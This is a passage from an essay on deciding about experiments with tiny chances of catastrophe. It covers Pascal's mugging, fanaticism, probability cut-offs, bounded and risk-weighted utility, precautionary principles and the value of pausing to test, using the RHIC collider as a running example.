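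Pascal's defence works here too. A future with 10^30 lives may never happen even if the collider is harmless, so the calculation must also include the probability of that future. If a future ten times larger is always less than a tenth as likely, larger futures add less and less to the expected loss.

### Stopping can also cause a catastrophe

Pascal considers only what might happen if he pays, and overlooks that another stranger with the same powers might reward people who keep their wallets. He has no evidence about which stranger is more likely to exist. Likewise, halting an experiment could cause a catastrophe, for instance by preventing a discovery that would have averted one.

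Let p be the probability that the experiment causes a catastrophe, and let q be the amount by which its results would reduce the probability of some other catastrophe. If either catastrophe would cost L, running the experiment changes the expected loss by

(p − q) × L.

A larger L makes this number bigger but can't change its sign. So someone who argues for a halt by pointing to the size of the future still has to show that p is larger than q.

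Suppose p is 10^−15. Asteroids pose an extinction risk of roughly 10^−8 a year, or one in a million per century. Nobody could say whether the experiment's results would improve our chance of deflecting such an asteroid by something closer to one in a million or one in a trillion. At one in a million, q would be 10^−12, and with 10^17 lives at stake, running the experiment would save almost 100,000 expected lives. At one in a trillion, q would be 10^−18, and running the experiment would lose about 100 expected lives.

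The possible harms and benefits do not always cancel out. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate of the risk from influenza laboratories on actual infections and simulated outbreaks. A defender of the research would need comparable evidence that it prevents pandemics, because the mere possibility that it might does not offset a measured danger.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the story to a pub, where a stranger wants Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger doesn't need to claim magical powers, because everyday actions already have some minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. If chances that small should decide whether to run a collider, they should also decide everyday choices such as whether to buy someone a drink.

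### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative to expected value for handling tiny probabilities has implausible consequences of its own. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and so on.

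| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90 percent |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50 percent |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten for a tiny extra risk, so each seems worth taking. But someone who takes all 50,000 has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night. There are only three ways out:

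- **Fanaticism** accepts the last ticket as better than the first. On this view, a tiny enough chance of a large enough good outweighs any sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.
- **Timidity** refuses one of the trades, and would still refuse it however large the new prize was.
- **Giving up transitivity** means accepting that each ticket is better than the one before but denying that the last is better than the first. Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone without it can end up paying for a series of swaps that leads back to where they started.

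The same problem arises for losses, even with numbers far smaller than 10^50,000. Suppose that a gamble always gets worse if the number of deaths triples while their probability halves. This seems cautious, since the expected number of deaths rises by half. Starting from 1,000 certain deaths, 14 steps lead to a 1-in-16,384 chance of 4.8 billion deaths. After 29 steps, if future lives count, the gamble is about a 1-in-540-million chance of 7 × 10^16 deaths. Anyone who accepts every step must think this last gamble is worse than killing 1,000 people for certain. Avoiding that conclusion requires naming a step where tripling the deaths no longer outweighs halving their probability.

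Timid theories run into trouble even when the stakes are modest. Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change the rescue so that, in 99 of every 100 cases where it would have worked, it saves 10,000 people, and in the remaining case it saves 999. This is clearly better, since a successful rescue almost always saves ten times as many people and never saves more than one fewer. Repeating the change 1,000 times, each time raising the larger number and lowering the smaller by one, gives a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and a 90.1 percent chance of saving nobody. A theory that ranks the original 10 percent chance above this, however many people the alternative would save, implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

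### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Most philosophers treat fanaticism as a sign that a theory is wrong. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it is worse. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund speculative physics research with a tiny chance of allowing an enormous number of blissful lives in the far future. He admits that funding the physics seems wrong, but people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

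Wilkinson's arguments do not assume that we should maximise expected value. In one about scale, somebody holds that no prize with a probability of one in a trillion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If such a prize could still be better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying everything at stake by 1,000 reverses the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If it could not, then even the most trivial sure good beats a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything. In that case, there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as we like, such that a vast prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one.

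His strongest argument is about things we cannot affect. Suppose we care about the total value of the world, including its past, and are very unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. A modest sure gain raises the total to a given level only if the rest of the world happened to fall just short of it, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast gain does so one time in a trillion, however far short the rest fell. If we are uncertain enough about the past, the gamble is more likely than the sure gain to reach any given level.

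Almost everyone accepts stochastic dominance, the principle that an option with a better chance of reaching every level of value is better. Under this principle, even opponents of fanaticism should take the gamble while they are uncertain how good life was in the Indus Valley. But they know in advance that if they learned exactly how good it was, they would no longer prefer the gamble, whatever the answer. Wilkinson finds it absurd that they must either take the gamble or spend years on archaeology to reach a conclusion they can already predict.

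But fanatics have a similar problem. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Suppose you hold a ticket for one such game and somebody offers to swap it for a ticket to another. Once you learned what your ticket had won, you would always want to swap, because every prize is finite and the other ticket's expected value is infinite. Yet the two tickets are equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to games like this even without expected value theory.

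Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, presents the conflict as two proofs. Three principles together imply fanaticism: stochastic dominance, the rule against preferences we know we would give up after learning more, and the rule that adding the same value to every outcome should not change a ranking. But the first two alone imply that fanaticism is false, so nobody can consistently hold all three. Supporters of fanaticism must therefore give up something attractive, as Wilkinson has shown its opponents must too.

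### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The most direct way to stop the mugger is to treat his one-in-10-quadrillion chance as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should ignore all very small probabilities when calculating, no matter what is at stake. He points out that people who always maximise expected utility can end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. The idea of ignoring very small probabilities goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game.

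Supporters of ignoring tiny probabilities have proposed very different cut-offs. According to Kosonen, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for similar reasons. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but allows people to set different cut-offs within reason. Buffon and Condorcet would have ignored a risk at the supernova bound of 2 in 100 million for the RHIC collider, but Monton would not.

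Buffon based his cut-off of one in 10,000 on the chance of one man's death. But a one in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Under a cut-off as low as Monton's, 1 in 2 quadrillion, that risk would still count, but such a low cut-off does little to prevent fanaticism. Kosonen's argument implies that someone who uses Monton's cut-off must still give up any sure good for a large enough prize with a probability just above it.

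Another difficulty with ignoring tiny probabilities is deciding what counts as one possibility. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is obviously worth playing, but every outcome has a tiny probability, so a player who ignored tiny probabilities would have nothing left to consider. Beckstead and Thomas suggest listing the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only those at the extreme ends, where the chance of doing at least that badly or that well is below the cut-off.

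Under this repair, the verdict changes abruptly at the cut-off. A laboratory could lower the probability of a catastrophe from just above the cut-off to just below it, then make the possible catastrophe as large as it liked without changing the verdict. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, makes the related point that people who simply ignore small risks will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Once an experiment's risk was below the cut-off, they would see no reason to make it safer.

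Kosonen describes two further problems with ignoring small probabilities. Combining gambles can push the probability of each outcome below the cut-off, so people who use one may value a combination differently from its parts. A trader can exploit this by selling them things they could have kept for free. They can also approve an action that is fine for each person separately but bad for the group. If someone fires into the air at a crowded celebration, each person enjoys the excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, yet the falling bullet will probably hit somebody.

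Monton also argues that people live only once, so they don't make enough decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that the fate of the world depends on countless decisions by many people, and Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that nearly everyone would want us to maximise expected value across a long series of decisions. These replies work well for research grants or medical treatments, but less well for experiments that might kill everyone, because a catastrophe ends the series and no later success can make up for it.

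Another proposal is to ignore possibilities because they are outlandish, whatever probability we give them. Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, contrasts a man who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic with a warlord who offers to release medicine that would save millions of children. Both want only pocket change and are probably lying, but warlords and medicine exist. The proposal seems right about dragons, but it is harder to apply at the frontier of physics. A burning atmosphere might have sounded outlandish to anyone who had not heard Teller explain how it could happen.

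### A collider run in a thousand parts

Cut-offs have another weakness that matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a ten-year collider programme has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and a government ignores risks below one in 100 million. The programme is a hundred times over the cut-off. The laboratory then divides it into 1,000 parts of three or four days and asks for permission to run each part. If the danger is the same in every collision, each part has a risk of one in a billion, which is ten times below the cut-off. The government approves all 1,000 requests and has accepted a risk of

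1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000 ≈ 10^−6,

the same one in a million that it would have refused, with 8,000 expected deaths.

Expected value avoids this problem because each part also has only a thousandth of the benefit. If the whole programme fails the break-even rule, so does every part. Splitting the programme also doesn't work if the danger depends on an unknown fact that the first collisions would reveal, because the first part then has almost all of the risk and stays above the cut-off.

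People often slice a risk into negligible parts without meaning to. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Somebody could reasonably call that negligible, but a person who crossed this way once a day for 70 years would face an 18 percent chance of injury. Lewis argues that risks of one in a million or more are not like Pascal's mugging at all. By that standard, the three-in-a-million chance in the story about Compton was an ordinary risk that someone had to weigh.

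An obvious fix is to apply the cut-off to the whole programme, but the programme's risk is itself part of a larger risk from all the colliders that people will ever build. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of hitting it. If each operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid strikes the Earth, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. To avoid this, operators must consider what the others could do, so the right choice for each depends on people they may never meet. A regulator who still wants a cut-off should at least decide what it applies to before any laboratory submits an estimate.

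### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) proves that, under certain assumptions, uncertainty about extreme outcomes makes the expected loss so large that society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount now to protect the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

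The theorem starts from the fact that we have to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve. If we know its average and spread exactly, the chance that the next outcome is ten standard deviations below average is less than one in 10^23. If we have estimated both from only five observations, the chance is about 1 in 2,500. Our uncertainty about the spread gives the distribution a fat tail, so more extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly.

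Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption that people value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. In one common version, if consumption falls to a tenth, an extra unit becomes 100 times as valuable. The expected value of an extra unit is the sum of its value at each level of consumption multiplied by the probability of that level. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the last, the terms shrink by a factor of ten each time and the total is finite. If each fall is only ten times less likely, the terms grow tenfold each time and the total is infinite. In Weitzman's model, the tail is so fat that each further fall eventually becomes almost as likely as the last, so the total is always infinite.

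Weitzman avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people pay to reduce their risk of death. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on that minimum, which is very hard to estimate.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to risk, and society can't learn about the danger and act in time. The assumption about risk is the easiest to doubt, because people don't behave as if avoiding near-zero consumption had unlimited value. If they did, they would give up almost everything they own to remove a one-in-10^30 chance of ruin.

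Nordhaus's point about learning applies better to the climate than to some experiments. The planet warms over decades, so people have time to notice that things are worse than expected and change course. If the atmosphere had caught fire, nobody could have changed course. An experiment allows time to learn only if it proceeds in stages or the danger develops slowly.

If the number of present and future lives is finite, the expected loss from a collider that might kill everyone is also finite. Weitzman's warning still applies in a weaker form. When the distribution of losses has a fat tail, most of the expected loss can come from outcomes that nobody has observed, in which case the assumed shape of the tail determines the answer.

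### Capping the loss or weighting the risk

A theory of bounded utility sets a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. For example, suppose that losing N lives is as bad as

N / (1 + N / 10^12)

separate deaths. For small disasters, this is almost exactly N. The death of all 8 billion people alive counts as about 7.9 billion deaths. But losing 10^17 lives counts as slightly less than 10^12 deaths, and so does losing 10^30. If the benefit of an experiment is worth 1,000 lives, the stopping threshold can never fall below

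1,000 / 10^12 = 10^−9,

or one in a billion, however large the future might be. Without the cap, 10^17 lives would give a threshold of one in 100 trillion.

The cap stops the mugger, since no promise or threat can be worth more than the limit. Kosonen notes that bounded utility follows from the standard axioms of decision theory, so it is the orthodox view among decision theorists. But the limit of 10^12 was arbitrary. A limit of 10^15 would lower the threshold a thousandfold, and we can't determine by experiment which limit is right.

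In a bounded theory, even enormous additional harms hardly matter when value is near its limit. Kosonen describes a coin toss that creates a huge number of unhappy lives if it lands heads and gives one person a lollipop if it lands tails. A bounded theory can recommend making the number of unhappy lives far larger in return for a second lollipop. Beckstead and Thomas add that the value of helping people now would depend on how well things had gone in remote galaxies, because past successes might already have brought the world's value close to its upper limit.

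The philosopher Lara Buchak developed another alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, which lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If an experiment brings a benefit B with probability 1 − p and a loss L with probability p, its risk-weighted value is

r(1 − p) × B − [1 − r(1 − p)] × L,

where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(x) = x². When p is small, (1 − p)² is about 1 − 2p, so the catastrophe gets a weight of about 2p instead of p. The stopping threshold is then half of what it was. With 8 billion lives at stake and a benefit worth 1,000 lives, it falls from 1.25 in 10 million to 0.6 in 10 million.

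This theory affects promises and threats differently. Bostrom's mugger promises a gain with a probability of 10^−16, which the cautious person reduces to 10^−32, so the promise would need to be 10^16 times larger to have the same effect. But if the mugger threatens a loss, the cautious person doubles its weight, so a threat half as large has the same effect.

Neither change removes the problem. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a tiny chance still gets some weight, so a large enough prize can make up for its improbability unless utility is bounded. Avoiding fanaticism without bounding utility would require the function r to be flat at both ends, giving almost no weight to extreme outcomes. This would amount to another cut-off, with the same abrupt change at the threshold.

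### When to stop relying on the number

Someone deciding about an experiment can't wait for philosophers to settle this, but they can check whether the decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand. They first work out the break-even probability, then the lowest and highest probabilities that informed people could defend. If both are on the same side of the break-even point, the decision is the same whichever is right. If the break-even point lies between them and they differ by more than a factor of a thousand, the result will mostly depend on who chose the probability.

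Whether RHIC passes this test can depend on whether future lives count. With six billion people at stake and a benefit worth 1,000 lives, the break-even probability is 1.7 × 10^−7. The supernova bound of 2 × 10^−8 is lower, so if the argument behind it is sound, the collider should run even if the true risk is close to the bound. With 10^17 future lives at stake, the break-even probability falls to 10^−14. One version of the supernova bound, 2 × 10^−8, is far above that, and the other, 10^−21, is far below it. Expected value therefore cannot settle whether to run the collider until physicists agree on which collisions can produce strangelets.

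A fanatic could reply that we should average over the uncertainty, but that replaces one unsupported probability with another. If we give equal weight to every power of ten from 10^−8 to 10^−21, the average is about 8 in 10 billion, which is well above 10^−14 and would mean stopping the collider. But 90 percent of that average comes from the highest of the 14 values, and nobody has evidence that it deserves a weight of one in 14 rather than one in a billion.

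Unlike a cut-off, the test doesn't reject a probability just for being small. The yearly risk from asteroids is tiny, but estimates of how often large ones strike differ by a factor of only about two, so a government can use them to decide how much to spend on telescopes. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* makes a similar distinction between a low objective chance, such as winning a lottery, and a low probability that reflects our ignorance of how the world works. The test also gives the same answer if a laboratory divides its programme into parts, because each part has proportionally less risk and benefit, and we know no more about either.

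The factor of a thousand is a judgement, and somebody could defend a hundred or ten thousand. Failing the test means that more arithmetic will not help. The decision-maker can look for evidence that narrows the range, as the measurements at Oak Ridge did for nitrogen several years after Trinity, or use a rule that doesn't need a probability. Failing the test does not justify running the experiment, because the true probability may be at the high end of the range.

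## Precautionary rules and the value of waiting

When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, a decision-maker can turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against grave harm before anyone has shown the harm to be probable. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, when there is a threat of grave or permanent damage, governments may not use the lack of "full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

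This wording rules out one excuse for doing nothing. It doesn't specify how much evidence of a threat is needed or what governments should do about it, and "cost-effective" means they still have to compare costs with benefits. Before RHIC's first run in 2000, for example, the principle would not have let Brookhaven refuse to study strangelets on the grounds that nobody had proved they exist. But the laboratory could have satisfied the principle by commissioning a review, as it did, and then running the collider.

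Other versions require more. The philosopher Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, compares the Rio text with the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a stricter version, under which people should phase out or greatly restrict any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. That rule would apply to RHIC only if a chain of five conditions counts as plausible when physicists had good reasons to doubt three of them.

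### Choosing the least bad worst case

The maximin rule compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it needs no probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gets you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks like the sensible choice, and maximin selects it.

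If you knew that the chance of a bullet was one in 10 million, you might well prefer A. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
- The worst outcome of taking it is unacceptable.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

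Plain maximin would have stopped RHIC for good, since the end of the Earth is worse than any loss to physics. Gardiner's version gives no clear answer. Nobody would accept the worst outcome, but physicists cared a lot about the gains, even if most other people did not. Physicists also had some information about the probability, although their bounds from supernovas differed enormously, and many of them thought that dangerous strangelets were not a realistic threat. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already given it a rough probability, even though the rule was supposed to work without probabilities.

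Economists have long objected that maximin suits only people with an infinite aversion to risk. Such people would choose a miserable life over an almost certain fortune that carried a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, which maximin's defenders assume are missing. But he concedes that the objection can work when the uncertainty has limits, for instance if a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. RHIC is such a case for anyone who trusts the supernova bound.

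Some economists argue that probabilities are never missing, because we can infer them from people's choices. Sunstein answers that we could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that wouldn't mean the dogs know the odds. Still, he thinks that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, and that regulators can usually put upper and lower bounds on them.

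A more damaging criticism is that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and prevents a possible catastrophe, nearly every rule recommends it. So, as Steel points out, the easy case doesn't tell us whether to keep following maximin when precautions require large sacrifices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes even the easy case, arguing that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

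Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) tries to extend the idea to costly precautions, with a separate principle for each kind of harm. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people underestimate the expected loss. Sunstein does not go as far as endorsing maximin. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

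By 2024 Sunstein had reduced the matter to how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people give up by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin would require banning it to avoid the $10 million loss, which would be foolish. RHIC is almost the reverse case, because its worst outcome was incomparably worse than any other, while a delay would have cost some money and postponed results by a few years. So his approach favours delay, provided physicists could have used the time to learn something.

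### Repeated risks of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) start from the fact that humanity cannot recover from ruin, just as a gambler who loses everything cannot return to the table. If every gamble carries the same independent risk of ruin, the chance of surviving them all approaches zero as their number grows. At a risk of one in 10,000 per gamble, ruin becomes more likely than not after about 6,900 gambles and 99 percent likely after about 46,000. Each gamble seems reasonable alone, and whoever survives it can use the same reasoning to justify the next. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were certain to happen, and that whoever proposes an action with such a risk must first establish with near-certainty that it is safe.

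The arithmetic is correct, but ruin becomes certain only if the risk keeps recurring without shrinking towards zero. If each experiment were half as risky as the one before, starting at one in 10,000, the total risk would stay below 2 in 10,000 however many experiments followed. Repeating a collider run also adds little danger if the outcome depends on a fixed fact about strange matter. The argument is a good reason to reject a policy of accepting one-in-10,000 risks whenever they come up, but a much weaker reason to stop a single experiment.

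Taleb and colleagues have another argument that does apply to a single experiment. Ruin is permanent, so they treat its harm as infinite, which means no finite benefit can outweigh any probability of it. This is fanaticism applied to harms. It also gives no way to choose between continuing an experiment and halting it, because halting has some tiny chance of leading to ruin too, which makes the expected harm of both options infinite.

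Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to harm that could spread through a whole system, so that it doesn't forbid everything. Critics had complained that under such a rule nobody could cross a road. Taleb and colleagues reply that one pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die. They also treat some risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Brookhaven could have tried to use this exception, since cosmic rays are natural variations of this kind. But physicists disagreed about which natural collisions resemble RHIC's, so a strict reading of the rule would have kept the collider off until they settled the question.

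Doubts about a scientific model make the rule stricter. Taleb and colleagues argue that greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes, both good and bad, more likely, and that a larger chance of great benefits can't compensate for a larger chance of ruin. They therefore reject the common argument that a model's weakness is a reason to ignore its warnings.

They applied their rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed, and called for severe limits on them. They did not apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, because they expected the harm from accidents to stay local. Gardiner had also counted modified crops as a good case for precaution. Sunstein now thinks that example looks "badly out of date". Rules that avoid estimating probabilities still rely on someone's judgement of which threats are credible, and that judgement can prove wrong within a decade or two.

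### When the precaution is also dangerous

Sunstein's best-known objection is that strong versions of the principle forbid halting an experiment as well as proceeding with it. Influenza research might start a pandemic, but stopping it might leave the world without a vaccine against a natural one. If both dangers are serious and plausible, a rule against running either risk forbids both options. Weak versions such as Rio's avoid this contradiction, but critics call them trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the argument that the principle is either trivial or incoherent.

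He finds most of the standard replies inadequate. Some defenders want the precautionary principle to apply only when the evidence of danger reaches a fixed minimum, but this does not help if the evidence that the precaution itself is dangerous reaches the same minimum.

The philosopher Per Sandin argues that a precaution makes sense only in relation to a particular danger. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics before an operation, the danger is infection, so resistant bacteria are irrelevant. But Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm.

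Others appeal to the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that a government regulation is itself an action, so any harm it causes is harm done. This answer holds for a government that bans an experiment, but it is weaker for a laboratory that cancels its own, because the laboratory is only refraining from acting.

Steel thinks the solution is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. A proportional precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. It must also be efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

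A total halt to influenza research could fail the consistency requirement if a plausible mechanism is enough evidence of danger, because the lack of a vaccine is plausibly dangerous too. The remedy is to require better evidence for both dangers, or to find a precaution without that drawback, such as stricter containment. Nobody had described a plausible way for a delay to RHIC to cause a catastrophe, so a halt there would have been consistent. Efficiency would then have favoured a less drastic step than cancelling the project, such as more theoretical work or a gentler start.

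| Rule | What it would have meant for RHIC before the first run |
|---|---|
| *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* | Study the danger and take affordable precautions, then run |
| Plain maximin | Never run |
| Gardiner's maximin | Do not run if the threat is realistic, its probability is unknown and the physics matters little; otherwise no verdict |
| *Irreversible and Catastrophic* | Delay, if that is cheap and likely to bring better evidence |
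| Taleb and colleagues | Do not run until safety is nearly certain |
| Proportionality, as Steel defends it | Take the cheapest precaution that deals with the threat, probably a delay or a gentler start |

### Is the principle incoherent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem sets out his theorem, which combines four conditions:

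- **Precaution:** if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to end in an equally bad fatal outcome, and the chance is not negligible, we should prefer the safer act.
- **Trade-off:** if an act's ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** we should never prefer an act to another whose outcome is at least as good whatever happens.
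- **Ordering:** our preferences between acts are complete and consistent.

A numerical example shows the conflict most easily, although Peterson used only rough likelihoods. Suppose plan A has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise gives excellent results. Plan B has a 0.8 percent chance, but its ordinary results are worse. Suppose B's lower risk exactly makes up for its worse results, so the two plans are equally good, as the trade-off condition allows. If 1 percent is also sufficiently more than 0.8 percent, the precaution condition requires us to prefer B. But B can't be both better than A and exactly as good. Peterson considered the other three conditions reasonable and concluded that the precautionary principle could not be a rule for choosing between actions.

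Boyer-Kassem rejects the trade-off condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof. By Peterson's own account, the intuition behind precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them even if the potential benefit is enormous. People who think this will deny that worse ordinary results can exactly offset a lower chance of catastrophe, so Peterson has assumed what they dispute.

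The precaution condition is also a poor statement of what cautious people believe, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. If one act could lead to catastrophe in one way, with a 2 percent chance, and another could do so in five separate ways, each with a 1 percent chance, the condition could favour the second act, although its total risk is about 5 percent.

Finally, the theorem applies only if the decision-maker can list every possible outcome. Some writers think precaution matters most when nobody can do this, as with the chemicals that were later found to destroy the ozone layer.

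These replies refute the proof, but anyone who refuses any extra chance of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits has to keep giving up benefits until the chance becomes negligible. They then have to say what counts as negligible, which raises all the difficulties of a probability cut-off.

### Mere possibilities

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that a principle based on the mere possibility of catastrophe also rules out the precautions it recommends, because somebody can always imagine a way for a precaution to cause a catastrophe. If Brookhaven had cancelled RHIC, for example, its physicists might have taken up weapons research and helped to start a nuclear war. Nobody can prove that this would not have happened, so a principle that forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe would forbid both running RHIC and cancelling it.

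Taleb and colleagues consider a similar complaint, that by their logic we should act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They reply that the monster could harm people only in Loch Ness. This is true but doesn't answer Manson's objection, because the catastrophes he imagines can be any size.

The better reply is to require a mechanism that the evidence supports, as Gardiner and Steel do. Physicists could say which steps towards a killer strangelet were doubtful and why, but nobody has evidence for most of the steps in the story about weapons research. Defenders of this reply have to accept that "plausible" is a rough judgement about probability. People can apply a precautionary rule without a precise figure, but they still need some idea of which dangers to take seriously.

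### Paying to find out

Expected value often supports waiting, even without a special precautionary rule. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a piece of wilderness that someone might develop. Development is irreversible, while leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an additional value, because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even for people who don't mind risk.

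Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. He found that people choose irreversible actions too often when they treat the average of uncertain future benefits as if it were certain.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since time runs in only one direction. Quasi-option value depends on how much flexibility a decision gives up. Halting an experiment usually rules out very few later choices compared with a catastrophe, which rules out all of them.

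Suppose an experiment has a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 10,000 if it is not, and the probability that it is unsafe is 0.002. The expected value of going ahead is

0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 10,000 = −10.02.

A ban has a value of 0, so a decision-maker who considers only these two options will choose the ban. Now suppose that a test costing 1, including the cost of the delay, would reveal for certain whether the experiment is safe. The laboratory would run the experiment if the test found no danger and cancel it otherwise. The expected value of pausing for the test is

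0.998 × 10 − 1 = 8.98.

Without the test, the best choice after waiting is still a ban, which is worth 0. With the test, the choice is worth 9.98 before subtracting the test's cost, so the quasi-option value is 9.98. Banning the experiment without testing would give up that value to avoid a danger that probably doesn't exist.

If the test provides no information, a ban is still the better of the two original options, but the laboratory has lost 1 by testing. The total is therefore −1, which is worse than an immediate ban. Most real tests fall somewhere between these extremes. The table is for a test that never gives a false alarm but may miss a real danger.

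| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | −10.02 |
| Ban | 0 |
| Pause for a test that always detects the danger | 8.98 |
| Pause for a test that detects it 90 percent of the time | 6.98 |
| Pause for a test that detects it half of the time | −1 |
| Pause for a test that teaches nothing | −1 |

A test that detects the danger half of the time is useless here. Even if the test found no danger, going ahead would have a slightly negative expected value, so the laboratory would cancel the experiment whatever the result. A test is worth running only if some result would change the decision. In this example, it has to detect the danger at least 55 percent of the time to justify its cost.

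If the test is decisive, pausing to test is the best choice when the probability of catastrophe is between one in 10,000 and 90 percent. Testing is better than going ahead above the lower limit, where the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost of 1, and better than a ban below the upper limit. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a thousand can therefore agree on the pause. Between one in 10,000 and about one in 1,000, going ahead passes the break-even rule, but testing first is still better.

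The test must also be safer than the experiment, as measuring nitrogen fusion in an accelerator was. If the only possible test is the full experiment, waiting has no quasi-option value unless new theory or other evidence is likely to appear.

A pause can pay in another way, by giving people time to make the experiment safer. Suppose the laboratory learns nothing about the danger but spends the same 1 on safeguards that cut the probability from 0.002 to 0.0002. The expected value of then going ahead is

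0.9998 × 10 − 0.0002 × 10,000 − 1 ≈ 7,

which is almost as good as the decisive test.

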